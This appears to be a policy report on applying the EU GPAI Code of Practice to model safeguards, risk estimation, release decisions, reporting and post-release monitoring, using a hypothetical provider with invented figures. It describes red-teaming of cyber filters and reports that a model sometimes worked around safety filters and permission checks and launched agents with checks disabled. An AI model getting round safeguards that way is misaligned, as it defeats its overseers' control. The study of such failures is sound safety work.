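The second factor should be the filter's miss rate on requests the model complies with. Brenholt's 5% is instead the miss rate on all harmful requests, including those the model would have refused anyway. Out of 10,000 harmful requests, the model complies with 200 and the filter misses 500. If 100 requests are in both groups, 1% get through, which is ten times the 0.1% estimated by treating the two safeguards as independent.

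The model and the filter may well fail on the same requests when an attacker is involved. A request that convincingly presents an attack as authorised security testing could fool both, especially if the filter is itself a language model with similar training. Brenholt can check this by running the filter on the 200 requests that the model complied with. If the filter misses 10 of them, the 0.1% estimate, which assumes independent failures, is about right. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the filter's miss rate is about 2% to 9%, so the share of requests that get past both safeguards could be between 0.05% and 0.18%. The estimate holds only for attacks like those in the test.

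Adding a stage to a safeguard does not always make it catch more harmful requests. Anthropic's cyber filter for Fable 5.1 starts with a probe that reads the model's internal activity and screens all traffic. The probe passes suspicious requests to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block them. This saves computing, but harmful requests that the probe misses never reach the second stage. If the probe missed 2% of harmful requests and the second stage missed 3% of those it received, the filter would miss about 5% (1 − 0.98 × 0.97).

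Monitoring can add protection that a single-request test does not measure. If Brenholt closes an account after ten flagged requests and the filter flags 95% of an attacker's requests, the attacker gets about 10.5 attempts per account. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the attacker has about a 1% chance per account and would need nearly 100 accounts to expect one success. An attacker who learns from each block would need fewer. Without account controls, the attacker could keep trying indefinitely against the same filter.

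### One model with and without product safeguards

The Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card shows how much one product layer can affect a model's behavior. Anthropic tested the same weights on the API without a system prompt, and on its chat app, claude.ai, with a nearly final version of the app's system prompt. Anthropic's production filters and monitoring were off in both cases.

| Test | Measure | API without a system prompt | claude.ai with its system prompt |
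|---|---|---|---|
| Single harmful requests | Harmless responses | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Single benign requests | Refusals | 0% | 0.34% |
| Long conversations about suicide and self-harm | Appropriate responses | 60% (±14) | 94% (±7) |
| Long conversations about child safety | Appropriate responses | 84% (±6) | 100% |
| Long conversations about elections | Appropriate responses | 90% (±5) | 88% (±6) |

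The single requests covered 16 policy areas in seven languages. The system prompt reduced the rate of harmful responses from 5.33% to 0.47%, but also led to a few more refusals of benign requests. It also changed how the five models compared. Fable 5.1 had the lowest rate of harmless responses on the API but was almost level with the best model on claude.ai.

The system prompt made no measurable difference for elections. This matters for Brenholt's second scenario, in which a companion app influences voters. A system prompt that works well against one harm may do nothing against another, so Brenholt cannot apply an average improvement to every risk.

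The app's results do not apply to the API's customers, because Anthropic changed the claude.ai system prompt before launch to correct weaknesses in how the model talked about self-harm. Anthropic encourages API developers to add comparable safeguards, but if the developer of a companion app ignored this advice, the model's performance there would be closer to the 60% result. The developer's own system prompt could also make the model's answers worse, because Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent models to follow system prompts that told it to assert falsehoods it judged to be low-harm.

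These figures are limited evidence of systemic risk. Self-harm is not one of the four specified risks, and an AI model played the user in the long conversations. Anthropic's graders were also deliberately strict on single requests, counting many answers as harmful because of their procedural detail even when the answers discouraged drug use. But the comparison holds the weights constant, so it is good evidence that scores from the bare API can differ greatly from scores in a product.

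For cyber offence, the card gives detailed results only for tests without safeguards. In a test based on flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 developed working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts. Anthropic did not report capability scores for Fable 5.1 because the model's filter blocked requests throughout these tests. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests, so Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. This conclusion is reasonable for users who ask openly, but checking whether it also holds for attackers who disguise their purpose requires adversarial tests.

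Products can also differ in how they respond to a blocked request. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article about the earlier Fable 5, reports that Anthropic's own apps sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8, while the API refused them unless the evaluator enabled a fallback. It also reports that the pass rate on the Agents' Last Exam benchmark was 22.8% for tasks that Fable 5 answered itself and 17.6% for tasks that the safeguards diverted. The combined score of 22.0% mixes results from two models, and evaluators could separate them only by searching the logs.

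### Attacking the safeguards

To test Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards, Anthropic used a helpful-only language model as an automated attacker, allowing it up to 400 calls to the protected model. The attacker learned when the safeguards had blocked it and could return to an earlier point to try something else. A program checked whether the attacker had achieved a concrete goal in a closed environment. This is a better test than a fixed list of bad requests because the attacker adapts. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

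Outside testers also attacked it:

- Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce exploits for known flaws. It never obtained a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but did so in four sessions with the help of a second, less capable model.
- 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon.
- Gray Swan's automated attacker obtained useful information for 2 of 200 questions, both of them dual-use (relevant to defence as well as attack).

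Anthropic expects that less capable models would have produced comparable results on their own in the four successful sessions. If so, Fable 5.1 added little to the risk. The testers could have checked this by repeating the tasks with only the second model. Brenholt should include such a comparison in its own tests, because real attackers can combine products from several companies.

Trajectory Labs also spent much less time than a serious attacker might. Ten professionals working for three months, roughly the attackers described in the Code's glossary, would have about 4,800 hours, 65 times as many as Trajectory Labs had. The tests are therefore good evidence that the safeguards resist casual misuse, but weaker evidence that they would resist a well-funded group.

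Sometimes the model itself gets around a safeguard. While monitoring internal use, Anthropic found rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or faulty permission checks, and very rare cases of it launching other agents with permission checks disabled. These cases occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, while the model was trying to finish the user's task. Permission checks for Brenholt's coding agent, which works for hours without supervision, therefore need testing in long ordinary tasks as well as under attack.

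### Safeguards that change after release

A provider can change a filter overnight without altering the model's weights. Fable 5 went through two such changes within about six weeks. In July, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported on a new filter that blocks "in over 99% of cases" a jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls. Because the figure concerns a known technique, it is little evidence of how well the filter would block a new one.

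The second change loosened the safeguards. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 knowing that its biology filter would block many legitimate requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company reduced those blocks by about 85% while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Because the aim was to stop blocking harmless requests, protection need not have fallen by the same amount. The Code's recitals encourage such precision, giving the example of reducing biosecurity risks without unduly limiting useful biomedical capabilities. A new test is needed to show whether the narrower filter still catches dangerous requests.

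Brenholt should therefore record the date and settings of every safeguard test. It could also keep a set of past attacks and rerun them whenever it changes the filter, the system prompt, the agent's tools or the rules for vetted access. That would catch old weaknesses that return, though finding new ones would still take skilled attackers.

### Models with published weights

The exemption for open-source models does not cover models with systemic risk, as the European Commission's third draft of the Code explained. A provider that publishes the weights of such a model has the same duty under Article 55 as one that keeps them private. The final Code does not forbid publishing the weights, and lists it as a way to give external evaluators access.

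Publishing a model's weights changes which test result matters, because an attacker can then run the model without a filter and retrain it to stop refusing. If Brenholt published the weights of its coding model, the relevant result for the criminals in its first scenario would be the helpful-only version's 62 tasks instead of the agent's 9.

The provider can still meet the duty if it fine-tunes the model as an attacker would, gives it good tools, and shows that the risk remains acceptable. Appendix 3.3 would then require little testing of refusals or filters, because the decision would not depend on them.

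If the model is too capable for this, the provider can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights by filtering the training data. It should then test how much expertise, data and computing power an attacker would need to put the knowledge back. Filtering is probably more promising for specialised biology than for hacking, which uses many of the same skills as ordinary programming.

Measure 5.1 also mentions withholding the weights at first. The provider could offer the model through an API, watch for misuse and publish the weights later, which would give defenders time to fix the flaws that the model can find. The provider could also publish a filter alongside the weights. Honest companies such as the airline could use it against abusive customers, but an attacker would not install it.

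This standard favours closed companies, because a provider with a filter on its servers may be allowed to release a model that an open-weight provider would have to withhold. Supporters of open release can object to this, but the difference reflects what attackers can do in each case, and Measure 5.1 expressly takes the release strategy into account. The objection is stronger if the AI Office accepts a closed provider's filter after light testing while judging open-weight models by the worst case, and the remedy for that is to test the filter more rigorously.

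Providers can also argue that publishing a model adds little risk if an equally capable one is already available for download. The Code is partly consistent with this reasoning. Models less capable than a downloadable one are exempt from Commitment 6, on protection against theft, and assessing two of the specified risks involves a comparison with what attackers can do without the model. But Commitment 5 has no such exemption, and the Brenholt Mini example showed that models with equal scores can pose different risks. A provider that relies on this argument should test both models in the same attack setup.

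A third argument is that open weights improve scrutiny, since researchers can test the model in any configuration without the provider's permission. They do, but finding a flaw is less useful when the provider cannot fix it everywhere. Anthropic could add a filter after a jailbreak, but nobody can recall every downloaded copy of an open-weight model. Methods for removing safeguards will also improve while those copies stay the same, so the provider must allow for stronger attackers than those it can imitate today. For deliberate misuse, at least, it does not have to guess which products others will build, because the worst configuration starts from the unprotected model, which it can test itself.

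## Estimating the risk, deciding whether to release, and reporting

Brenholt still has to estimate how many more real attacks would succeed because of its coding agent and how much damage they would do, because the scores from its hacking tests do not measure risk. It then has to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

### From a scenario to an estimate

Measure 3.3 requires Signatories to model each systemic risk by specifying the pathways from the model to the harm. Measure 3.4 then requires them to estimate the probability and severity of that harm. Both steps must use methods that are at least state of the art. The European Commission's text allows many formats for the estimate, from a single word such as "moderate" to a matrix that pairs a percentage range with a range of damage in euros.

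The Code does not prescribe how to calculate the risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method developed at the research organisation SaferAI and tried out mainly on cyber offence. The method multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. It estimates the chance of success by dividing the attack into steps. The calculation is done first for attackers who make little or no use of AI, then for attackers who have the model. The difference between the two results is the risk that the model adds.

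The table applies this approach to Brenholt's first scenario, in which a criminal group locks the records of 60 hospitals. All the figures are invented, and each step's percentage is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded.

| Input or result | Without the model | Model fully elicited | Model with safeguards | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an unknown flaw | 8% | 20% | 10% | Model tests, converted by experts |
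| Writing code to exploit it | 25% | 50% | 30% | Model tests, converted by experts |
| Entering the hospitals' networks unnoticed | 20% | 20% | 20% | Past incidents |
| Locking the records before anyone intervenes | 50% | 50% | 50% | Past incidents |
| **Success per attempt** | 0.2% | 1% | 0.3% | The four steps multiplied |
| Attempts per year | 50 | 50 | 50 | Assumption about attackers |
| **Successful attacks per year** | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.15 | Attempts × success |
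| **Attacks added by the model** | – | 0.4 | 0.05 | Difference from the first column |

The fully elicited model adds two successful attacks every five years, and the model with safeguards adds one every 20 years. If each attack costs €80 million (also invented), the expected added damage is €32 million a year without safeguards and €4 million with them. The €4 million average is somewhat misleading because the added damage would be zero in most years, so Brenholt should report the frequency of attacks and the damage per attack separately. A verbal matrix could lose even more information, since a provider might describe both versions as "probability: unlikely, impact: high" although one adds eight times as many attacks as the other.

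### Inputs from tests and assumptions about use

Only the first two rows of the table use results from model tests, and they do so indirectly. A score of 62 out of 100 on practice tasks does not translate directly into a 20% chance that the model will find an unknown flaw in a hospital's remote-access program.

Murray and colleagues use expert judgement to make this conversion. They rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and choose about five. For each one, they ask experts how likely a criminal group would be to complete a given step of the attack if that task were the hardest its AI model could reliably solve. The experts answer alone, discuss their answers and then revise them. The researchers can then use the revised answers to estimate this probability for any new model from its benchmark score.

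There is still little evidence that such judgements are accurate. To test their review process, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. The expert's objections do not show that the original numbers were right. The researchers acknowledge that data on harm from AI is too scarce to validate such models properly.

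The number of attempts depends entirely on how people will use the product, so no test of the model could reveal it. Brenholt assumes that criminals will make 50 attempts a year whether or not its agent exists, but a cheap and capable tool may attract new attackers or let existing ones try more often. Suppose that Brenholt has set a limit of 0.1 added attacks a year. If attackers with the safeguarded agent made 67 attempts instead of 50, about 0.2 attacks a year would succeed, which is 0.1 more than without the model. A third more attempts would therefore use up the whole limit.

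The choice of baseline matters just as much. If attackers without the model succeed in 0.1% of attempts instead of 0.2%, the safeguarded agent adds 0.1 attacks a year instead of 0.05. If criminals already have rival models that let them succeed 0.25% of the time, Brenholt's agent adds only 0.025 attacks a year compared with those models. But if every provider measured itself against its rivals, each could report a small addition while the total kept rising. Measure 3.4 does not specify which baseline to use, or whether to count only the added attacks, so Brenholt should show the result for both baselines.

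### Risk tiers and acceptance criteria

Under Measure 4.1, each Signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and justifies them in its Framework. For the four specified risks, the criteria must include systemic risk tiers. The Signatory must define these tiers by the model's capabilities, and may add propensities, risk estimates or other suitable metrics. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. For other risks, Signatories may use different criteria only if tiers are unsuitable.

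Brenholt's limit of 0.1 added attacks a year is a risk estimate, so it cannot be the only criterion for cyber offence. Brenholt also needs a capability tier, such as the one in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template written for a hypothetical developer. A model reaches that tier if, when fully elicited, it has 50% reliability on hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours.

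A tier can quickly become outdated. METR published this example tier in August 2025, and according to later estimates from the UK's AI Security Institute, frontier models with a large token budget already exceed it. A developer that copied the template today would have to add a higher tier. The same models do much worse with a small token budget, so a tier is measurable only if the Framework also specifies the testing conditions.

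A provider can measure a capability tier before any product exists and without guessing what criminals will do. But the tier stays the same whether Brenholt sells the agent to 1,000 vetted companies or to anyone with a credit card. Murray and colleagues similarly object that the thresholds in current company frameworks measure only a source of risk and miss factors such as attackers' behaviour. Brenholt can use the capability tier to decide when strong safeguards are necessary, and the risk estimate to check whether they are sufficient in the actual product. In METR's template, too, much of the response to the cyber tier happens in the product. Before release, the developer has to check the identity of customers who want advanced cyber functions, monitor for misuse, and filter inputs and outputs.

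If Brenholt combined capability and behaviour into one score, it would have to justify the weights. Emmerson and colleagues let users of their public dashboard choose how much capability counts towards a model's rating, and this choice can substantially change both the ratings and the rankings. A company that chose the weights after seeing its results could probably find weights that gave it a favourable score.

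The Code only partly prevents such adjustments. A Signatory must confirm its Framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, but by then it may already have most of its test results. It can update the Framework later, though it must record how and why in a changelog and give the AI Office access within five business days. Before accepting a release decision, the AI Office should check whether the Signatory changed its criteria after testing began.

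The Framework must also estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, Signatories have discussed combining their forecasts into an industry view. These forecasts affect products directly because Measure 4.2 requires a company to act if it can foresee that a risk will soon be unacceptable.

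### The safety margin and the decision

The elicited model would add an estimated 0.4 attacks a year, which exceeds Brenholt's limit of 0.1. With safeguards, the estimate is 0.05, which is below the limit. But Measure 4.1 also requires a safety margin, which must allow for changes in the sources of risk, errors in the assessment, and failures of the safeguards. If Brenholt multiplies the 0.05 estimate by three to provide this margin, the result is 0.15, which exceeds the limit.

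Brenholt has to specify which figure it is multiplying by three. If it multiplied the success rate with safeguards, that rate would rise from 0.3% to 0.9%, and the model would add 0.35 attacks a year instead of 0.15. Both margins are threefold, but the larger one covers the possibility that the safeguards are much weaker than the tests suggested.

There is no standard way to choose the factor, but the Code mentions the historical accuracy of similar assessments. OpenAI's forecasts from simulated conversations could be off by a factor of five, and one was off by far more, even though they concerned everyday misbehaviour, which is easier to count than attacks on hospitals. A threefold margin is therefore not especially cautious.

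A probability distribution avoids the need for a single factor. Murray and colleagues ask experts for a best guess and a plausible range for each input, then repeatedly draw random values from these ranges and calculate the risk each time. Suppose this left Brenholt 95% sure that the true number of added attacks lies between 0.01 and 0.25 a year, with 0.05 as the middle estimate. If the uncertainty is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 20% chance that the true number exceeds Brenholt's limit of 0.1. Management would then have to decide whether that chance is acceptable, which is a clearer question than whether three is the right multiplier.

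Because the safeguarded model fails, Brenholt must not release it as planned. Measure 4.2 requires Brenholt to first make the risk acceptable, for instance by adding safeguards or restricting who gets the model, and then repeat the assessment.

If a better filter reduced the success rate from 0.3% to just under 0.27%, the estimate would pass even with the margin. But Brenholt could hardly verify such a small improvement, because distinguishing the two rates would take about 200,000 trials of each version.

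Restricting access is more promising. Suppose Brenholt sells the agent only to vetted customers, so that attackers can use it in 20 of their 50 attempts. In those 20, the agent raises the chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, which adds 0.02 attacks a year, or 0.06 with the margin. The product now passes, although the model's capabilities and tier have not changed.

Brenholt must also decide whether the overall systemic risk is acceptable. This is harder because locked hospital records and manipulated votes can't be measured in a common unit. Brenholt could at least check whether several risks are just below their limits and whether one event could trigger another.

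### The dispute over guidance

*Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) criticises the rules for specifying what companies must measure without providing a concrete method, so each company must develop its own. Some of the passages it quotes resemble an earlier draft and are not in the final Code, but the criticism also applies to the final text. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that the Code gives examples of formats but lacks specific guidance on presenting estimates usefully while still showing the uncertainty.

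Their review also contains the best arguments for flexibility. Numerical scores are easy to compare, but they can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. Harms such as discrimination are hard to estimate clearly, and there is no relevant historical data on loss of control. A single risk may also involve many interacting scenarios. A compulsory formula would force companies to produce numbers in all these cases, and people might trust the numbers more than they should.

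On the other hand, vague estimates are hard to prove wrong. Almost any outcome would fit a company's prediction that its model will "significantly" increase cyberattacks. Murray and colleagues point out that if the company predicts a tenfold increase in damage, others can later compare this with the real figures. Regulators in other fields do set numerical limits. In US aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours.

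The right amount of flexibility depends on the risk. For cyber offence, past attacks provide a baseline, damage can be measured in money, and researchers have published a workable method. Measure 3.4 allows a provider to report cyber risk only as "moderate", but because it also calls for state-of-the-art estimation, a provider that does so should have to explain why it could not be more precise. Loss of control has no comparable baseline, and a precise figure would mostly reflect the assumptions of whoever produced it. Brenholt's election scenario falls between the two. Brenholt can count the people who received a message, but it can only guess how many changed their vote because of it.

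The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) gives a detailed interpretation of another part of the chapter, Commitment 8, on who within a company is responsible for systemic risk. It analyses the wording, draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and provides a checklist. There appears to be no equivalent for Measures 3.3 to 4.2, where companies arguably have a greater need for one. Such a report could ask providers to list every input, its source and its range, even if it did not prescribe a formula.

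### Assumptions about products in the Model Report

Brenholt explains its decision to the AI Office in its Model Report. Under Measure 7.1, the report describes how people have used the model, how Brenholt expects them to use it, and how the risks and safeguards differ between versions. Under Measure 7.3, it also explains the uncertainties and assumptions about the model's use and integration into AI systems.

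A statement such as "we expect customers to use the agent responsibly" would be useless here, because nobody could check it or see how it affected the estimate. Brenholt could instead set out each assumption with its basis and the consequence of an error, as in this invented extract:

| Assumption | Basis | If the assumption is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting keeps attackers from using the agent in 30 of 50 attempts | Test purchases under false identities | The agent adds up to 0.05 attacks a year instead of 0.02 |
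| API customers with a command line use it only for software development | Terms of use and a customer survey | Attackers can avoid the agent's vetting |
| The airline's assistant cannot run code | The airline's own statement | A version that Brenholt has not tested is in use |
| Customers let 10% of agent sessions run overnight | Brenholt's usage data | Accidental damage is more or less likely than estimated |

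Brenholt can check the first and last assumptions itself but needs information from customers to check the other two. Such a table would show the AI Office where the estimate is weakest, which test scores could not show.

The report must also present the evaluation results behind the estimate, including how scores compare across model versions and test settings. Signatories must attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can use these samples to see whether a test resembled the product.

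Measure 7.2 requires the report to give a detailed justification for accepting the risk, and the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Brenholt can derive one condition from its calculation. With a threefold margin, the agent stays within the limit as long as attackers use it in no more than 33 attempts a year. Brenholt will not detect every attempt, so if it expects to detect half, it should treat the justification as no longer valid once it has detected 17 in a year. Other conditions could be a new tool for the agent or a published jailbreak that works on it. If any of these conditions occurs, Brenholt has to update the report.

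The AI Office may not see the provider's assumptions about use until after the product is on sale. If the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider may submit an interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days late. The interim report must contain the justification and its limits (Measure 7.2), but it need not include the assumptions about use (Measure 7.3) or the system prompt (Measure 7.1). The AI Office could therefore have the provider's conclusion for about three weeks without the product information needed to check it.

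### The model specification and the system prompt

Measure 7.1 also requires a model specification, a description of how the provider intends the model to behave. It must cover the principles the model should follow, how the model should prioritise principles and instructions, the topics on which it should refuse, and "the system prompt". The singular is puzzling because each product may have its own system prompt.

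Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a policy brief published by the research organisation GovAI, interprets these requirements by their purpose, which Chan takes to be helping the AI Office judge whether the safeguards suit the risks. The brief proposes four criteria:

1. The specification includes every intended behaviour that could significantly affect systemic risk. If a company advertises how long its agent can work alone but has no principles on autonomy, something is probably missing.
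2. The principles are detailed enough. A rule against helping to build biological weapons, for example, should make clear whether the model may still give general facts about them.
3. The specification explains how the model should handle significant conflicts, such as a user's request that clashes with a rule against risky actions. It need not cover every conflict, since even 30 principles form 435 pairs.
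4. It includes the system prompts of all the provider's own AI systems that use the model.

Chan argues convincingly for the fourth criterion. The system prompt for xAI's Grok 4 chat product included an instruction to take a non-partisan view on certain political questions, but the API's prompt did not. An official who saw only the chat prompt might overestimate how well the model resists political manipulation elsewhere. Chan adds that even if Measure 7.1 did not require all the prompts, the AI Office could probably request them under Measure 10.1 as part of the description of how AI systems integrate the model.

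According to the brief, providers probably do not have to submit the system prompts of other companies' products, because they cannot foresee these before release. Brenholt would therefore submit the prompts for its chat assistant and coding agent, but not the one for the companion app in its second scenario. The third criterion is then the most informative about the app. If the specification lets a customer's instructions override the user's interests, the app's owner can make the model campaign covertly. After release, Brenholt could also describe the common types of instructions its API receives, without revealing any customer's text.

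### What the public can see

Companies share most of this information only with the AI Office. Under Measure 10.2, Signatories publish summaries of their Framework and Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove anything that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary of a Model Report must describe the results and safeguards in general terms, but the Measure does not expressly require it to include the assumptions about use, the conditions under which the justification fails, or the test samples.

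METR's template gives an idea of what a public Framework can reveal. The November 2025 revision commits the developer to run light evaluations before giving the model new tools, so a reader would know that this change to the product triggers a test. But the template leaves the company to fill in its reasons for choosing such trigger points. METR also warns that it does not consider the template state of the art or believe that it reduces risks to acceptable levels, so a company that only filled in the blanks would have a weak Framework.

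OpenAI and Anthropic, both Signatories, state their assumptions about products in different places in their 2026 documents. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra includes them in the definition of a risk level, since the Critical level for cybersecurity assumes suitable tools and access. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes them with the test results, giving separate figures for the bare API and the claude.ai app. Anthropic's approach is more useful for learning about a particular product, while OpenAI's makes it clearer which capability the safeguards have to contain.

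To repeat a calculation like Brenholt's, an outsider would also need to know how many attackers the company expects, how often they would succeed without the model, and how well the company's vetting works. Companies have good reason to keep some details of vetting and filters secret, since attackers would read them too. That concern hardly applies to the assumed number of attempts or the size of the safety margin. Publishing these would let outside experts challenge the two inputs that decided Brenholt's case.

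## Monitoring the model in products after release

Brenholt's decision to release its coding agent depends on assumptions about how many attackers will get past its vetting and what its API customers will build. Once the agent is on sale, Brenholt can check these assumptions against real use. According to the glossary in the European Commission's text, this monitoring lasts from the day a model goes on the market until the provider stops offering it.

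### What Signatories must monitor

Measure 3.5 requires Signatories to monitor the model's capabilities, propensities, affordances and effects so that they can judge whether a systemic risk may have become unacceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update. They must also use their best efforts to gather information to forecast when they will reach the next risk tier.

The duty is stricter for a Signatory's own products. If it provides or deploys AI systems that contain its model, it must monitor the model "as part of these AI systems". Brenholt therefore has to watch how the model behaves in its chat assistant and coding agent, with their actual system prompts, filters and tools. No such rule covers the airline's assistant. There, Brenholt only has to take into account a list of 11 example methods, which include:

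- collecting feedback from users and offering anonymous reporting channels
- paying outsiders who find flaws
- searching software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media for patterns of use
- logging inputs and outputs, or analysing data about them, in ways that protect privacy
- recording breaches of the terms of use and the incidents that follow

The Signatory can choose among these methods, but the monitoring as a whole must be "appropriate", meaning suitable and necessary for assessing and mitigating the risk. User feedback alone would not be suitable for Brenholt's election scenario, because people who don't notice that a companion app is manipulating them won't complain. Independent evaluators, who get free access to the model after release, may notice some of what the provider misses.

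### What a provider can learn about products

How much a provider can observe depends mainly on how the model reaches its users.

| Route to users | What the provider can observe | What it usually cannot observe |
|---|---|---|
| Its own product | Whole sessions, including tool use and user feedback | What people do with the results |
| Another company's product, through the API | Requests and replies, including the customer's instructions, tool descriptions and settings | How many people use the product; whether staff check the replies; which other models it uses |
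| Published weights | Public traces, such as modified copies, forum posts and malware | Almost all actual use |

API traffic can reveal much about a product's design. For example, Claude Code sends the API a setting for how long the model should think, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. If a customer of Brenholt changed a similar setting, Brenholt could see this without asking. But it wouldn't know what the customer's software did with the answers, or whether an attacker was using another company's model for the remaining steps.

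Contracts can fill some of these gaps, as the recital on cooperation in the European Commission's text suggests. Brenholt could require API customers to state which tools they connect and whether people review the output, and to report material changes. Negotiating this with thousands of small customers would be impractical, and some would regard their product's design as a trade secret. It makes more sense to start with the customers with the riskiest tools or the largest audiences.

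Brenholt must also add what it learns to its description of integrations under Measure 10.1, including how the software components feed into each other. It must keep this description for at least ten years after the model's release and give it to the AI Office on request. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

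The words "insofar as the Signatory is aware" mean that Measure 10.1 does not itself require Brenholt to investigate the airline's assistant. But Measure 3.5 requires appropriate monitoring, and Brenholt is aware of whatever that monitoring reveals. A provider that avoided looking at its API traffic could keep its description short, but it would struggle to show that its monitoring was appropriate.

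When a model's weights are published, the provider has to rely on publicly visible traces of its use and on what users and researchers choose to report. The duty to monitor ends when the provider withdraws the model, even though downloaded copies remain in use.

### Privacy limits

Conversations with an AI model can contain medical details, trade secrets and other people's personal data. The Code does not exempt Signatories from data protection law. Under the GDPR, a company that processes personal data on a customer's behalf generally has to follow that customer's instructions, so Brenholt cannot freely search the airline's conversations for its own purposes.

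Rare misuse is hard to find without intruding on many innocent people. Suppose that customers run a million sessions a day with Brenholt's coding agent, and 10 of them are attacks (all figures in this example are invented). Brenholt's monitoring software catches every attack but also wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent sessions. Staff would have to read about 1,000 innocent sessions a day to find the 10 attacks, or about 100 for each attack. Checking only a random 1% of sessions would reduce the intrusion, but Brenholt would then find only about one attack every ten days.

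Brenholt can answer some questions with much less data. It needs only the start and end times of sessions to check its assumption that 10% of them run overnight. To learn which tools API customers connect, it can count tool descriptions automatically and discard the conversations.

Privacy choices also affect the conditions in Brenholt's Model Report. Brenholt expected to detect half of all attempted attacks, so it treated its justification as invalid once it had detected 17 in a year. If more customers opted out of logging and the detection rate fell to a quarter, 17 detections would imply 68 attempts, about twice the number the justification allows, so Brenholt would have to lower its trigger to nine detections.

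### When the Model Report needs an update

Under Measure 7.6, a Signatory must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks no longer holds in some material respect. The Measure gives five examples of such grounds:

1. One of the conditions that the Signatory listed in the report has occurred, such as Brenholt's 17th detection.
2. The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed or will change materially, for instance through further post-training (training after the initial, general phase), additional tools or more computing power at inference.
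3. The model's use or its integrations into AI systems have changed or will change materially.
4. A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
5. New developments cast serious doubt on the external validity of the tests, testing methods have improved materially, or the assessment appears materially inaccurate for another reason.

Most of these can happen without any change to the weights. If many API customers started letting Brenholt's model control web browsers, the model's integrations would have changed materially even though Brenholt had done nothing. An incident with a rival's companion app could also count if the rival's model was similar.

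The Code doesn't define "materially". A sensible test is whether the change could push the risk estimate over its limit. With vetting, and including the threefold margin, Brenholt's agent adds an estimated 0.06 successful attacks a year, and the limit is 0.1. If more computing power raised the success rate of attackers who use the agent from 0.3% to 0.37%, the estimate would reach 0.102. Brenholt could hardly measure such a small rise in the success rate, so it should treat any large increase in computing power as material.

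The deadline depends on who made the change. If the provider deliberately changes the model, it must complete a new full assessment and the updated report before it offers the changed model on the market. Giving the coding agent a web browser probably counts as such a change, because it creates a new model version. If a customer adds the browser, Brenholt has a "reasonable amount of time" after it finds out to complete the assessment and report.

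Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, based on a new full assessment. They can skip this routine update in three cases:

- The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report.
- The Signatory will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model qualifies as similarly safe or safer for every identified risk.

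The exception for unchanged models is a weakness because it does not mention use. A model with the same weights and tools could grow to ten times as many users without needing a routine update. The third example of grounds for an update could still apply, but only if the provider's monitoring detected the growth.

Companies may also interpret these triggers narrowly. Under xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), integrating a model into "xAI's systems" may trigger new tests or an updated report if the integration materially increases risk. The list of triggers doesn't name other companies' products, although a more general trigger could cover them. xAI also promises a full assessment at least once a year, which is half as often as the six-month rule can require.

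### Reporting serious incidents

Commitment 9 requires Signatories to track, document and report serious incidents. Besides their own monitoring, they must review sources such as police and media reports, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell downstream companies and users where to report incidents. The deadline for the initial report depends on the harm.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the initial report |
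|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days |

A provider must report a serious incident if its model was involved, or was reasonably likely to have been involved, even indirectly. The initial report describes the harm, the chain of events, the model's involvement and the provider's response. The provider must then send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident. Within 60 days of resolving it, the provider must send a final report that analyses the root cause, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed. The Commission published a template based on these requirements on 4 November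 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

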